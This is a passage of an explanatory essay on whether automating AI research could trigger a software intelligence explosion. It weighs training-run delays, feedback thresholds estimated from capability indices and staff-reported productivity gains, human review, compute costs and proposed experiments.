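A new model can't do research until it has been trained, and frontier training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider this the most significant delay. It is a problem for their calculation, in which the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If progress were ten times as fast, software efficiency would double almost seven times during a three-month run. If all progress had to wait for a new pretrained model, each model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last.

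A company can improve a pretrained model many times without pretraining a new one, through post-training and better scaffolds, as companies already do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so companies might keep shortening both. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company has to choose between training the same model in half the time and training a better one in the same time. Companies have so far had good reasons to choose the better model.

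*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies how this delay changes the mathematics. In the usual formula, every improvement feeds back immediately, but real models arrive in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time". One of his examples is an old thought experiment about AI researchers who run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years.

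If no doubling can take less than three months, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast, and from then on their speed rises 16-fold a year. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough, however fast the gains per generation grow. If it does fall that quickly, even a fixed gain per generation is sufficient.

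This doesn't refute Chan and colleagues, who expect years of progress in months, not infinite progress. Ord thinks a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that outpaces any exponential without ever becoming infinite. His work is more useful as a guide to what to watch, since a company that keeps shortening the time between models may be closer to runaway growth than one with larger gains and a fixed schedule. (His *r* is a different quantity, equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*, though its threshold is also 1.)

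### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

All these limits affect how much one improvement contributes to the next, which Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate directly. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same.

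They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which corresponds to an *r* of 1. At that value, the loop keeps going only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. Each doubling comes with 4.5 points, so those points must together make research twice as productive, or about 15 percent more productive per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. To meet the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times, or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. The average over 16 points can hide such an increase, because the latest points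 may have added much more than the first ones.

In October, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model claimed a 12-fold gain. Even if that figure were accurate, it wouldn't settle whether gains compound from one model to the next. That model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so it would need a larger gain.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an Epoch AI estimate that software efficiency, including post-training, has recently improved tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent per point, below the reported 9 percent. But effort has probably grown faster lately too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop falls short, but the data are weak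 and better figures could easily change that conclusion.

Gains could compound without AI-only development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the useful feedback from an improvement with the extra difficulty it creates, and people can remain part of the process. Suppose a better model could make research 10 percent more productive, but only 60 percent of that gain survives review, testing and integration into the next model. The remaining 6 percent outweighs a 5 percent rise in difficulty, so gains grow from one generation to the next. If only 40 percent survived, the remaining 4 percent would be less than the rise in difficulty, and gains would shrink. Faster human review could therefore be enough to make a company's gains compound, with no change in its AI.

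Burtsev's model also explains why speed is a poor test of whether gains compound. A company can progress quickly because it has many chips and good researchers, even though each gain contributes less to the next. Another can cross the threshold but accelerate so slowly at first that nobody notices. Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each gain at either of two companies leads to further gains worth 70 percent of its value at that company and 40 percent at the other. The total is 110 percent, so gains grow across the pair.

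Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that software alone will produce an explosion. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he predicts that AI will become far better than people at completing coding tasks and finding bugs, but that the software systems around those tasks will remain under largely the same constraints, limiting much of the gain. Complexity could plausibly reduce the gains too, since the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped much less in combination than their separate gains suggested. Such losses would make improvements compound less from one model to the next, even if AI did all the research.

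Chan and colleagues agree that current productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably close. They disagree with the sceptics mostly about how fast research effort grows when AI labour multiplies and experiment compute doesn't. An *r* of 1.2 is enough for an explosion if effort grows in step with AI labour, but *r* has to be above 3 if effort grows only a third as fast, and no central estimate comes near that. Nobody has measured how effort grows with AI labour, so today's evidence can fit both views from Toner and colleagues' workshop, a feedback loop or mundane tools.

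A company's income adds a slower feedback loop that could relieve the shortage. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but the loop depends on investors, electricity and permission to build data centres. Local opposition in the United States ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

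Experiments could answer part of the question. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful ideas they find. Cunningham and colleagues propose running a cheaper version with AI agents in place of people, or surveying research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A test at the scale of the largest models needs as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run it.
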